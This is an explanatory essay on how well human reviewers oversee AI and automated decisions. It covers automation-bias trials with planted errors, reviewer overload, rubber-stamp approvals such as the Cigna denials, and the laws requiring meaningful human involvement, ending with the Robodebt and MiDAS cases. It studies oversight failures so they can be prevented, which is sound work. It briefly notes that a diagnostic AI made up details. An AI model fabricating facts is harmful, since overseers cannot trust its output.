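Researchers plant errors in the system's advice and count how many the reviewers miss, because an average over all cases is a poor measure of what reviewers do when the system is wrong.

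*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

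Physicians given unaltered ChatGPT advice scored 84.9 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (confidence interval 8 to 20). Only half of the second group's cases contained an error, so if the whole loss fell on those cases, it came to about 28 points on each. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation in which wrong advice lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals well below their unaided level.

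*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect among radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from a simulated system that they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

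| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The set-up was artificial, since a real product would be unlikely to go from a perfect record to 30 percent errors. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found a smaller drop in clinicians' accuracy, from 62.5 percent with correct advice to 40 percent with wrong advice.

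*EduPanel* (2026) gives both figures needed for the bank's calculation. EduPanel is a system of three AI agents that rates videos of teaching. Its designers planted errors among its ratings and had experts check the ratings. The experts objected to 44 percent of the planted errors and to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 percent of the four-point errors but only 29 percent of the two-point errors.

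Some faults, such as the bank's rule about employment gaps, are hard to see in any single case. The EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

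### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two possible reasons: people overlook signs of an error, or they think the machine's judgment is better than their own. The report cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected labels that they were told came from an AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which describes a similar labeling experiment, people with a favorable view of AI left more errors uncorrected. Skeptics changed more labels that were already right, but they were more accurate overall. *Bias in the Loop* also describes a weak tendency for people to report fewer errors when reporting them took more work.

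The bias varies between groups. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, received AI advice and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 3.9 percent for cadets. The gap doesn't prove that training works, because cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training, and the physicians in Pakistan had training too.

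Errors are also much rarer in practice than in these experiments. Suppose a reviewer with the EduPanel experts' catch rate and false-alarm rate checks 1,000 proposed loan approvals, of which 2 percent are wrong. She objects to about 9 of the 20 bad approvals and 98 of the 980 good ones, so only about one in twelve of her objections is justified. If she learns which objections were justified, she has good reason to object less often, and she will then catch fewer errors. If 30 percent of the approvals were wrong, as in the later part of the mammogram experiment, about two thirds of her objections would be justified.

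Time pressure makes this worse. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, says that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*). But haste can't be the whole explanation, because the physicians in Pakistan had more than twelve minutes per case and many still followed the flawed advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people also defer more when an answer is harder to verify independently.

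Another cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees. A loan officer who opens a file marked "refuse" may read it for reasons to refuse. If the file had carried no recommendation, she might have noticed the letter about parental leave first.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer who rarely does the work unaided may also get worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find adenomas. It compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some in the three months before the AI was introduced and the rest in the three months after.

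The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The HMP Global Learning Network reports a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. An analysis that adjusted for patients' age and sex still linked exposure to the AI with lower detection.

The study was observational, with no random assignment of centers or patients and no comparison group of centers without AI. Anything else that changed in those months could have contributed to the drop. Patients examined without AI after it arrived may also have differed from earlier patients in ways that age and sex don't capture. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against blaming AI alone. There is also contrary evidence from a study by Okumura and colleagues, which the editorial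 *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes as a reassuring sign that doctors who use such tools keep learning.

Even if AI caused the drop, the study by Budzyń and colleagues doesn't show that doctors got worse at catching the AI's mistakes, because it measured how well they found adenomas without AI. The two skills are probably related, since a doctor who would have overlooked a growth herself is less likely to notice that the AI missed it.

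### When there is more to review than people can read

Even a careful reviewer can be overwhelmed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed. The company roughly met that goal in the tenth month. Because the company had also grown, the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only to 1.5 times its earlier level.

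| Share of code changes with | Before the growth | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

By a rough calculation from these figures, people commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before, but the number of changes that no other person had looked at grew about ninefold.

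The share of changes that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature shortly after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. It's weaker evidence that the lost review was unnecessary. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, which may take longer when fewer people read the code. Many faults never lead to a revert, because developers fix them with another change or live with code that is hard to maintain. The number of reverts also matters, because the company has to deal with each one. At April 2026 usage levels, the estimated number of reverts per developer was 1.4 times as high as without AI, although the total number of changes had risen by more.

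Human review has declined elsewhere too, though the evidence is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organizations. A second person reviewed about 80 percent of changes that showed no trace of AI. The typical rate for AI-written changes was 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. Review fell most among "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many AI agents at once. A second person reviewed fewer than 30 percent of their changes, down from about 50 percent in early 2024.

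In extreme cases, reviewers may sign a system's decisions without examining them. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a program at the American health insurer Cigna that compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and procedures the company accepted for it. Company doctors had to sign the denials, and they reportedly signed more than 300,000 in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete and said the process sped up payment for routine claims. The doctors had the power to change each decision, as the definition of human review requires, but if the figures are right, they could not have read the patients' files.

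### Can a review requirement do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green argues that requiring human oversight can be worse than useless. Governments require it to get the benefits of algorithms without the harms. This works only if people can oversee the algorithms effectively, and he thinks the evidence suggests they can't. The requirement then creates a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed system without having to defend it, because a person is supposed to catch its mistakes. When the system makes a mistake, the person who signed off is blamed, even though the vendor built the system and senior officials chose it.

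Suppose the program for the town's heating grant wrongly refuses widows under 67, and a clerk signs each refusal after glancing at it. When a widow complains, the town truthfully replies that an official reviewed her case, which makes the mistake harder to find. The town may reprimand the clerk for missing an error she had no time to see, while nobody examines the rule that caused it.

Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before it puts the system to use. He does not conclude that agencies should keep the algorithms and drop the reviewers. Walter (2023) draws a similar conclusion about the European Union's AI Act, arguing that organizations should rely on human monitors only where there is proof that the monitors prevent harm in the case at hand.

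The evidence is too mixed to fully support Green's argument. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, otherwise critical of human oversight, notes that child welfare experts in the United Kingdom corrected an algorithm's erroneous advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment with a large European savings bank, found that, contrary to critics' fears, a banker with the final say over AI investment advice did not override it inefficiently. The pooled experiments also include many tasks on which humans and AI together did better than either alone.

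Reviewers may miss errors because they are human or because of how organizations have arranged their work. TechDispatch (2025), a data-protection paper on human oversight, points to the second explanation when it lists operators' authority to decide among common wrong assumptions. A clerk who has to process 60 files a day and ask a manager before changing a refusal would miss errors even if she had no automation bias.

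### Redesigned review

An obvious remedy for anchoring is to have the reviewer judge before seeing the machine's answer. In 2026, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this order in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy American physicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the other gave theirs first. The AI then compared the two analyses and criticized both.

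In a trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians using conventional resources alone scored 75 percent. Those who saw the AI's answer before giving their own scored 85 percent, and those who gave their own first scored 82 percent. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points. If anchoring were the main problem, one would expect the AI-first group to do worse. However, the AI alone averaged 87 percent, so relying on it helped. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's answers, so the trial doesn't show which order is better when the AI is wrong.

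The trial also found anchoring in the AI's answers. When physicians went first, the AI could see their answers before writing an analysis that was meant to be independent. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. A bank that wants two independent opinions would have to store the system's answer before the loan officer enters hers.

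The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses on over 2,100 written cases. Combined independent opinions from people and AI models were more accurate than those from either alone, because people and models made different mistakes. With this method, nobody reviews anyone else's answer, so there is less opportunity to defer to it.

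Another approach is to show reviewers which recommendations need closer checking. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors planted for the study. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was an average of ratings from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9.

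That would recover a good part of the loss in the earlier trial if the two are comparable, but the traffic light is also produced by a machine. If all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green and the physician will have even less reason to look closely.

Stating a system's error rate plainly may also help reviewers catch its errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified patterns of dark and light cells with help from an AI. The researchers told one group that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time and another that it was right 80 percent of the time, which is the same information. On patterns where the AI was misleading, the first group made errors 13 percent of the time and the second 20 percent. A third group received no accuracy figure and made errors 29 percent of the time. Such a warning is easy to add, but the task was far simpler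 than deciding a loan.

An organization can also plant test errors among real cases. The reviewer would then see errors more often, and the organization could measure her catch rate instead of guessing it. Planted errors may do less to keep her vigilant. In *Bias in the Loop*, people who saw three errors at the start became slightly more likely to change correct labels, but this effect may be spurious. The organization would also have to remove the planted errors before they affected anyone.

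Giving reviewers more time is simple but adds many hours of work. An insurer that gave its doctors five minutes for each of 300,000 denials would need 25,000 hours of their time instead of 100. Reviewers who now have only seconds per case need more time, but the trial in Pakistan suggests that more time isn't enough by itself.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a more complete redesign with AMIE, Google's conversational system for medical diagnosis. AMIE interviewed the patient by text, with instructions not to give a diagnosis or treatment advice. It then wrote a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient. A physician later read and edited both, with the transcript available, and decided whether to send the message.

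In the trial, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. The 20 supervising physicians did not know whether AMIE or a person had conducted each interview. AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7 percent of scenarios, compared with 63.3 percent for nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3 percent for early-career physicians working under the same restrictions. Supervision took physicians about 40 percent less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

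The supervisors' edits did less well. Independent physicians who compared the diagnoses before and after editing found that the edits improved AMIE's diagnosis in about 7 percent of scenarios and made it worse in 22 percent. Edits improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 20 percent. This fits the pooled experiments, where reviewers add most to work weaker than their own.

Vedadi and colleagues give reasons for caution in interpreting the edits. The supervising physicians and the independent raters may have had different purposes for the notes, and the supervisors could not question the patient. A closer reading of the edits also showed that supervisors consistently corrected details AMIE had made up. The supervisors may therefore have been useful for checking facts and deciding whether a message was safe to send, even if they were less useful for rewriting the diagnosis.

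### When poor review justifies removing it

These results justify removing a bad reviewer only if the system does better alone. The comparison is easy to make if we assume that every objection reverses a decision, that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and that review is free. Under those assumptions, the cost rule implies that reviewers like the EduPanel experts reduce errors only if the system is wrong more than about 19 percent of the time. If it's wrong 2 percent of the time, they increase the errors per thousand decisions from 20 to about 109, which includes 11 they missed and 98 they introduced.

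Even then, the bank has alternatives to removing human review. It could ask a second person to confirm each objection before reversing a decision, which would eliminate many of the 98 new errors. It could also use reviewers where they are more effective. The professionals in the European experiment did not prevent discrimination when deciding individual cases, but an auditor could detect it by comparing refusals of men and women, and a lawyer could remove the rule behind it.

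Removing a useless review also does not make a bad system more accurate. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a denial probably catches almost no errors, so an insurer that stopped requiring her signature would make nearly the same decisions at a lower cost. But there would still be no one reading the files of patients whose claims the program had wrongly denied. To justify the change, the insurer would have to show that the program's denials were right. The doctors' signatures are no evidence of that, so someone would have to decide a sample of claims from the medical records without first seeing the program's answers. If many of the denials were wrong and no affordable form of review could catch them, it would be sensible to stop using the program.

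## When does the law require human review?

Some laws require a person to take part in certain decisions, however well the software performs. A bank might therefore have to keep loan officers involved in lending decisions even if its tests show that they add more errors than they remove. Whether such a law applies is a separate question from whether the system's rules and decisions are lawful.

The bank's rule about employment gaps shows the difference. EU equality law forbids lenders to discriminate by sex. The ban covers a rule that never refers to sex but puts women at a disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. Avoiding defaults is a legitimate aim, but the bank would have trouble showing that its rule is necessary, because it could record why applicants were out of work and count only job losses. An officer's signature on each refusal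 would not help, because the fault is in the rule. A bank with fair rules could still break data protection law by letting software apply them with nobody involved.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The article applies regardless of the technology, so it covers the three handwritten rules of the town's heating grant as well as a neural network.

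An organization may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it and sets suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision, so the law requires something like the appeals described earlier. An organization may base an automated decision on sensitive data, such as health records, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards in both cases.

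The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided who got a loan.

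The CJEU rejected that division of labor. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. Since the score played a determining role, the judges held that producing it was already an automated decision under Article 22. They reasoned that otherwise nobody would have to explain the result to OQ, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which an organization can break even if nobody invokes the right.

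A company that sells an expert system's conclusions therefore can't count on its customers' employees to provide the human involvement. But the ruling depends on how the customers behave. If loan officers regularly lent to people with poor scores after reading their files, the score would no longer determine who gets a loan, and SCHUFA would have a better argument.

### The proposal to change Article 22

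Lawyers disagree about when automation is "necessary" for a contract, because a person could nearly always have made the decision instead. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would settle this by applying the exception even when a person could have made the decision.

The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have changed their position more than once. In March 2026 *The Digital Omnibus*, by the campaign group EDRi, reported that an early Council draft had dropped the change. By May the Council had revived it, at least in part. The compromise text in the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) seems to restore the wording of a right, but its preamble allows an organization to automate a decision that a person could also have made. People could still obtain human intervention afterward.

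The member states agreed on a negotiating position on October 21, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament can begin once Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Until the Council and Parliament agree on a text, the current Article 22 applies.

### What makes human involvement meaningful?

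Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture" for a decision to fall outside the article, so adding a signature is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

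Uber deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud and argued that employees had made the decisions. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was more than symbolic, so Article 22 of the GDPR applied.

A person outside the organization can rarely tell whether anyone read their file. One way to find out is to request the data the organization holds. Turki (2026) notes in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights. The Digital Omnibus could weaken this tool too. Under the May draft, an organization could refuse or charge for a request if it could show that the person had an abusive intention.

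The United Kingdom has put the test into legislation. It kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. They are in Section 4A of the official British text, still titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, according to the unofficial copy in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting whether they will repay a loan. The Act sets no minimum time per case or minimum share of decisions that reviewers must change, but ministers can make regulations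 on which kinds of involvement count.

The British law is also more permissive than Article 22. An organization that uses no sensitive data can generally make a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, even if none of the three European exceptions applies. If it does, it must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Suppose the town's clerk signs every refusal of a heating grant. Whether her involvement is meaningful depends partly on how long she spends on a file, whether she can see the applicant's letters, and whether she can approve a grant that the program would refuse. If she has to ask a manager before changing anything, she lacks the authority that the European guidelines require. If she overturns almost no refusals, she may be signing without reading, or the program may nearly always be right. Planting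 a few test errors among her files would help to distinguish the two.

A reviewer who meets the legal test may still review poorly. A court would probably find that the physicians in Pakistan were meaningfully involved, although many of them followed flawed advice.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses the design of the system. Its Article 14 applies to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as assessing whether someone is creditworthy. Developers must build these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

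- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

The Act requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, not a person's approval of every decision. For some systems, it may be enough for someone to monitor the results and intervene when they look wrong. The Act explicitly requires individual checks in one area, remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for the police and border authorities.

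Article 14 requires that overseers be enabled to remain aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias that the Act names. This is a weaker duty than enabling them to resist it, and evidence from trials suggests that awareness alone doesn't prevent it. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and does not expressly require a test with planted errors. A regulator could still ask for such evidence, since it is hard to say that people can "effectively" oversee a system if they miss most of its mistakes.

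Many causes of poor review are also outside the developer's control. A well-designed screen does little to help a clerk review carefully with 60 files to finish by five o'clock. The Act addresses this in Article 26, which makes the organization using the system responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support, as the guide *EU AI Act human oversight* points out.

The Act does not cover every expert system. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out operations under rules defined solely by people, which probably describes the heating grant program. The Commission's 2025 guidelines, however, treat early medical expert systems as AI because those systems draw inferences from knowledge that experts encoded. The boundary between excluded and covered systems is therefore unclear. The Act would almost certainly cover a network like Straub's, with weights set by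 training or rules drafted by a language model.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to the National Law Review, the listed uses include credit assessment, and the regulated products include medical devices.

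### Clinical software in the United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22. For medical software, federal law instead offers developers a reason to keep a clinician involved. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, but a 2016 statute exempts software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
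2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Systems with readable rules are more likely to meet the last criterion. MYCIN could show a physician which rules had led to its advice, while a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. But the FDA considers clinicians unlikely to be able to review the basis of a recommendation when the decision is urgent. A program that advised on bacterial meningitis, as MYCIN did, could therefore fail the criterion despite its readable rules.

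In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on these criteria. Under the 2022 version, a program that gave one specific recommendation instead of a choice of options counted as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. This removes an incentive to pad the output with inferior treatments. It also leaves developers to make the initial judgment of whether only one option is appropriate, and specialists may disagree about that, as MYCIN's raters did about penicillin.

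The policy is a matter of enforcement discretion. The statute has not changed, and the FDA could reverse its position without a new law.

Software that fails the criteria can still be legal, but it counts as a device, and the developer may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective. Even then, device law does not require a clinician to review its output. In 2018, for example, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a clinician interpreting them.

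### Denials of care

Several American states require human review when a health insurer refuses to pay for care as medically unnecessary. Their laws differ in how much the reviewer must do.

| State law | In force | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 1120 | January 2025 | Only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may decide medical necessity, after considering the patient's history and circumstances |
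| Texas, Senate Bill 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make an adverse determination, "wholly or partly" |
| Maryland, House Bill 820 | October 2025 | An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Nebraska, Legislative Bill 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity |
| Arizona, House Bill 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment |

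Nebraska's wording is the easiest to satisfy formally, since an insurer could argue that a doctor's brief look gave the denial a basis other than AI. Arizona's law applies whether or not the insurer used AI. It bars the medical director from relying solely on a recommendation from any other source, including a program, a nurse or an outside contractor.

The Cigna doctors who reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each denial would have had trouble complying with the California and Arizona rules, because nobody can consider a patient's history in that time. It is less certain that the rules would have applied to those claims. Cigna's program compared diagnoses with a list of accepted procedures, which an insurer might describe as checking coverage rather than medical necessity.

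These laws restrict denials but let insurers automate approvals. That makes sense if the aim is to protect patients, since a wrongful denial can leave a patient without treatment, while the insurer bears the cost of a wrongful approval. There is a large gap, because state insurance law generally does not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, as most large American employers do. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public insurance for older people, require a physician or other suitable health professional to review a denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

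### A refused loan and a recommended treatment

Suppose the bank's system refuses loans with no officer involved, while a hospital's system reads patient records and recommends a drug to a physician. The main laws would treat them as follows:

| Law | Automatic loan refusal | Treatment recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Prohibited unless an exception applies, with human intervention on request under the contract and consent exceptions | Generally outside the article if the physician really decides |
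| AI Act, Article 14 | From December 2027, staff must be able to understand, override and stop the system | The same from August 2028, if the software is a medical device that needs outside certification |
| UK Act of 2025 | Allowed with safeguards, including human intervention on request | Outside the restrictions if the physician's involvement is meaningful |
| US federal law | No person required, but the bank must give specific reasons | Exempt from device regulation if it meets the FDA's four criteria |

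In the EU, the bank would probably rely on the contract exception. The data protection authorities interpret "necessary" narrowly, though they accept that a very large number of applications can make human handling impractical. The bank receives 10,000 applications a year, or about 40 per working day, which a few officers could handle, so its claim of necessity is weak under present law. It would be stronger under the Commission's proposal. Asking applicants for explicit consent would be safer, as long as those who decline have a real alternative.

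If a bank officer signs all the refusals at the end of the day, the decisions are still solely automated. A nominal reviewer is equally useless at the appeal stage. Suppose a woman explains that the gap in her employment was parental leave, and the officer replies that bank policy requires a refusal for any gap. She has spoken to a person who lacks the authority to change the result. The same objection would apply in Britain.

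In the United States, the bank's main duty would be the same with or without the officer's signature. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give the specific reasons for a refusal, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The bank would have to tell her that it refused her because of the gap in her employment, which at least gives her something to dispute.

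Whether Article 22 applies to the hospital depends on what the physician does with the software's recommendations. If she accepts every one unread, a patient could argue that the software made the decision. Since it used health data, the hospital would then need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A patient could also argue, based on the SCHUFA judgment, that the recommendation is itself a decision if physicians nearly always follow it. That case was about credit, so it is uncertain how far a court would extend it to medicine.

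The FDA's fourth criterion depends on whether the software is designed to let a clinician review the basis of its recommendations. A program that displays its rules and evidence can still qualify for the exemption if she ignores them. If it displays only the name of a drug, it isn't exempt, even if she considers the recommendation carefully and signs off on it. If the hospital let the software prescribe the drug itself, state laws that reserve prescribing to licensed professionals would also apply. Utah has waived that requirement for a trial of automated prescription renewals.

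## What happened when human review was removed from real decisions?

Utah's trial begins with a physician checking every renewal and is supposed to end with physicians checking only a sample. Governments in Australia and Michigan went further and let software accuse people of owing them money with little or no checking by staff. Since 2018, American clinics have also been able to test for diabetic eye disease with a program whose results no doctor has to confirm. The two government systems failed badly, while the eye test has worked well so far.

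### Robodebt in Australia

The Australian government ran a scheme, popularly known as "Robodebt", from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. People on these benefits reported their earnings every fortnight. The Department of Human Services looked for mismatches between these reports and the annual income figures that employers had given the tax office.

Before the scheme, a compliance officer investigated a mismatch, usually by getting payslips from the recipient or the employer. The department did about 20,000 of these reviews a year. After launching the automated version in 2016, it was starting about 20,000 a week. Under the new process, the recipient got a letter and had to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't respond, or confirmed only the annual figure, the software spread the year's income evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefit from the average.

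A simplified example shows how this creates a false debt. Suppose the benefit is 600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar above 100 that a recipient earns in a fortnight. A woman claims the benefit for 13 fortnights while she is out of work. She then stops claiming and works for the other 13 fortnights of the year in a job that pays 2,000 a fortnight. Her annual income is 26,000, or 1,000 a fortnight on average.

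| | Using her actual income | Using the average |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on the benefit | 0 | 1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | 600 | 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 150 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | 7,800 | 1,950 |
| Benefit paid | 7,800 | 7,800 |
| Debt | 0 | 5,850 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the software bills her for three quarters of what she received. Averaging would give the right answer for someone who earned exactly 1,000 every fortnight. But people often claim unemployment benefits because their income is not steady, so the method was least reliable for the people the department used it on.

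The compliance officers had reviewed the mismatch and also provided an input, the fortnightly earnings that the benefit rules require. The department automated the process without finding another source for those figures, and estimated them from averages instead. Officers had sometimes used averages before 2015, but the new system used them whenever a recipient did not produce better evidence, which could mean finding payslips from several years earlier.

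Newspapers were reporting complaints within months of the national launch. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, reported that the first letters did not include the phone number for the department's compliance helpline. The Ombudsman mainly recommended improvements to how the department ran the system, and the scheme continued.

The department had also received legal warnings, according to the *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an official inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the government's social policy department advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department neither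 appealed nor changed the system. Other recipients could not learn of the ruling because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Appeals corrected individual debts, but the same averaging rule kept producing new ones.

A court case ended this practice. Deanna Amato, a recipient whose tax refund the government had taken to pay a debt of more than A$2,000, sued in the Federal Court. When officials obtained her pay records, they found she had been overpaid by A$1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was not valid and stopped raising debts based on averages alone. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government repaid the roughly A$751 million it had collected, and the settlement added A$112 million. In September 2025 the government agreed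 to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices. It concluded that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. It recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with published rules and a clear way to seek review.

Human review of each debt could have caught the error only if the officer had the payslips and time to read them. An officer who checked only the annual figure would have found that the software had divided it correctly by 26. A lawyer could have caught the error by reviewing the rule, without looking at a single case. Lawyers did raise the problem in 2014, but the officials who received their advice did not act on it.

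### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared people's benefit claims with employers' records and opened a fraud case when they didn't match. According to the federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), it also spread a worker's quarterly earnings over the weeks of the quarter. As in Australia, this could make someone who lost a job halfway through the quarter appear to have hidden income.

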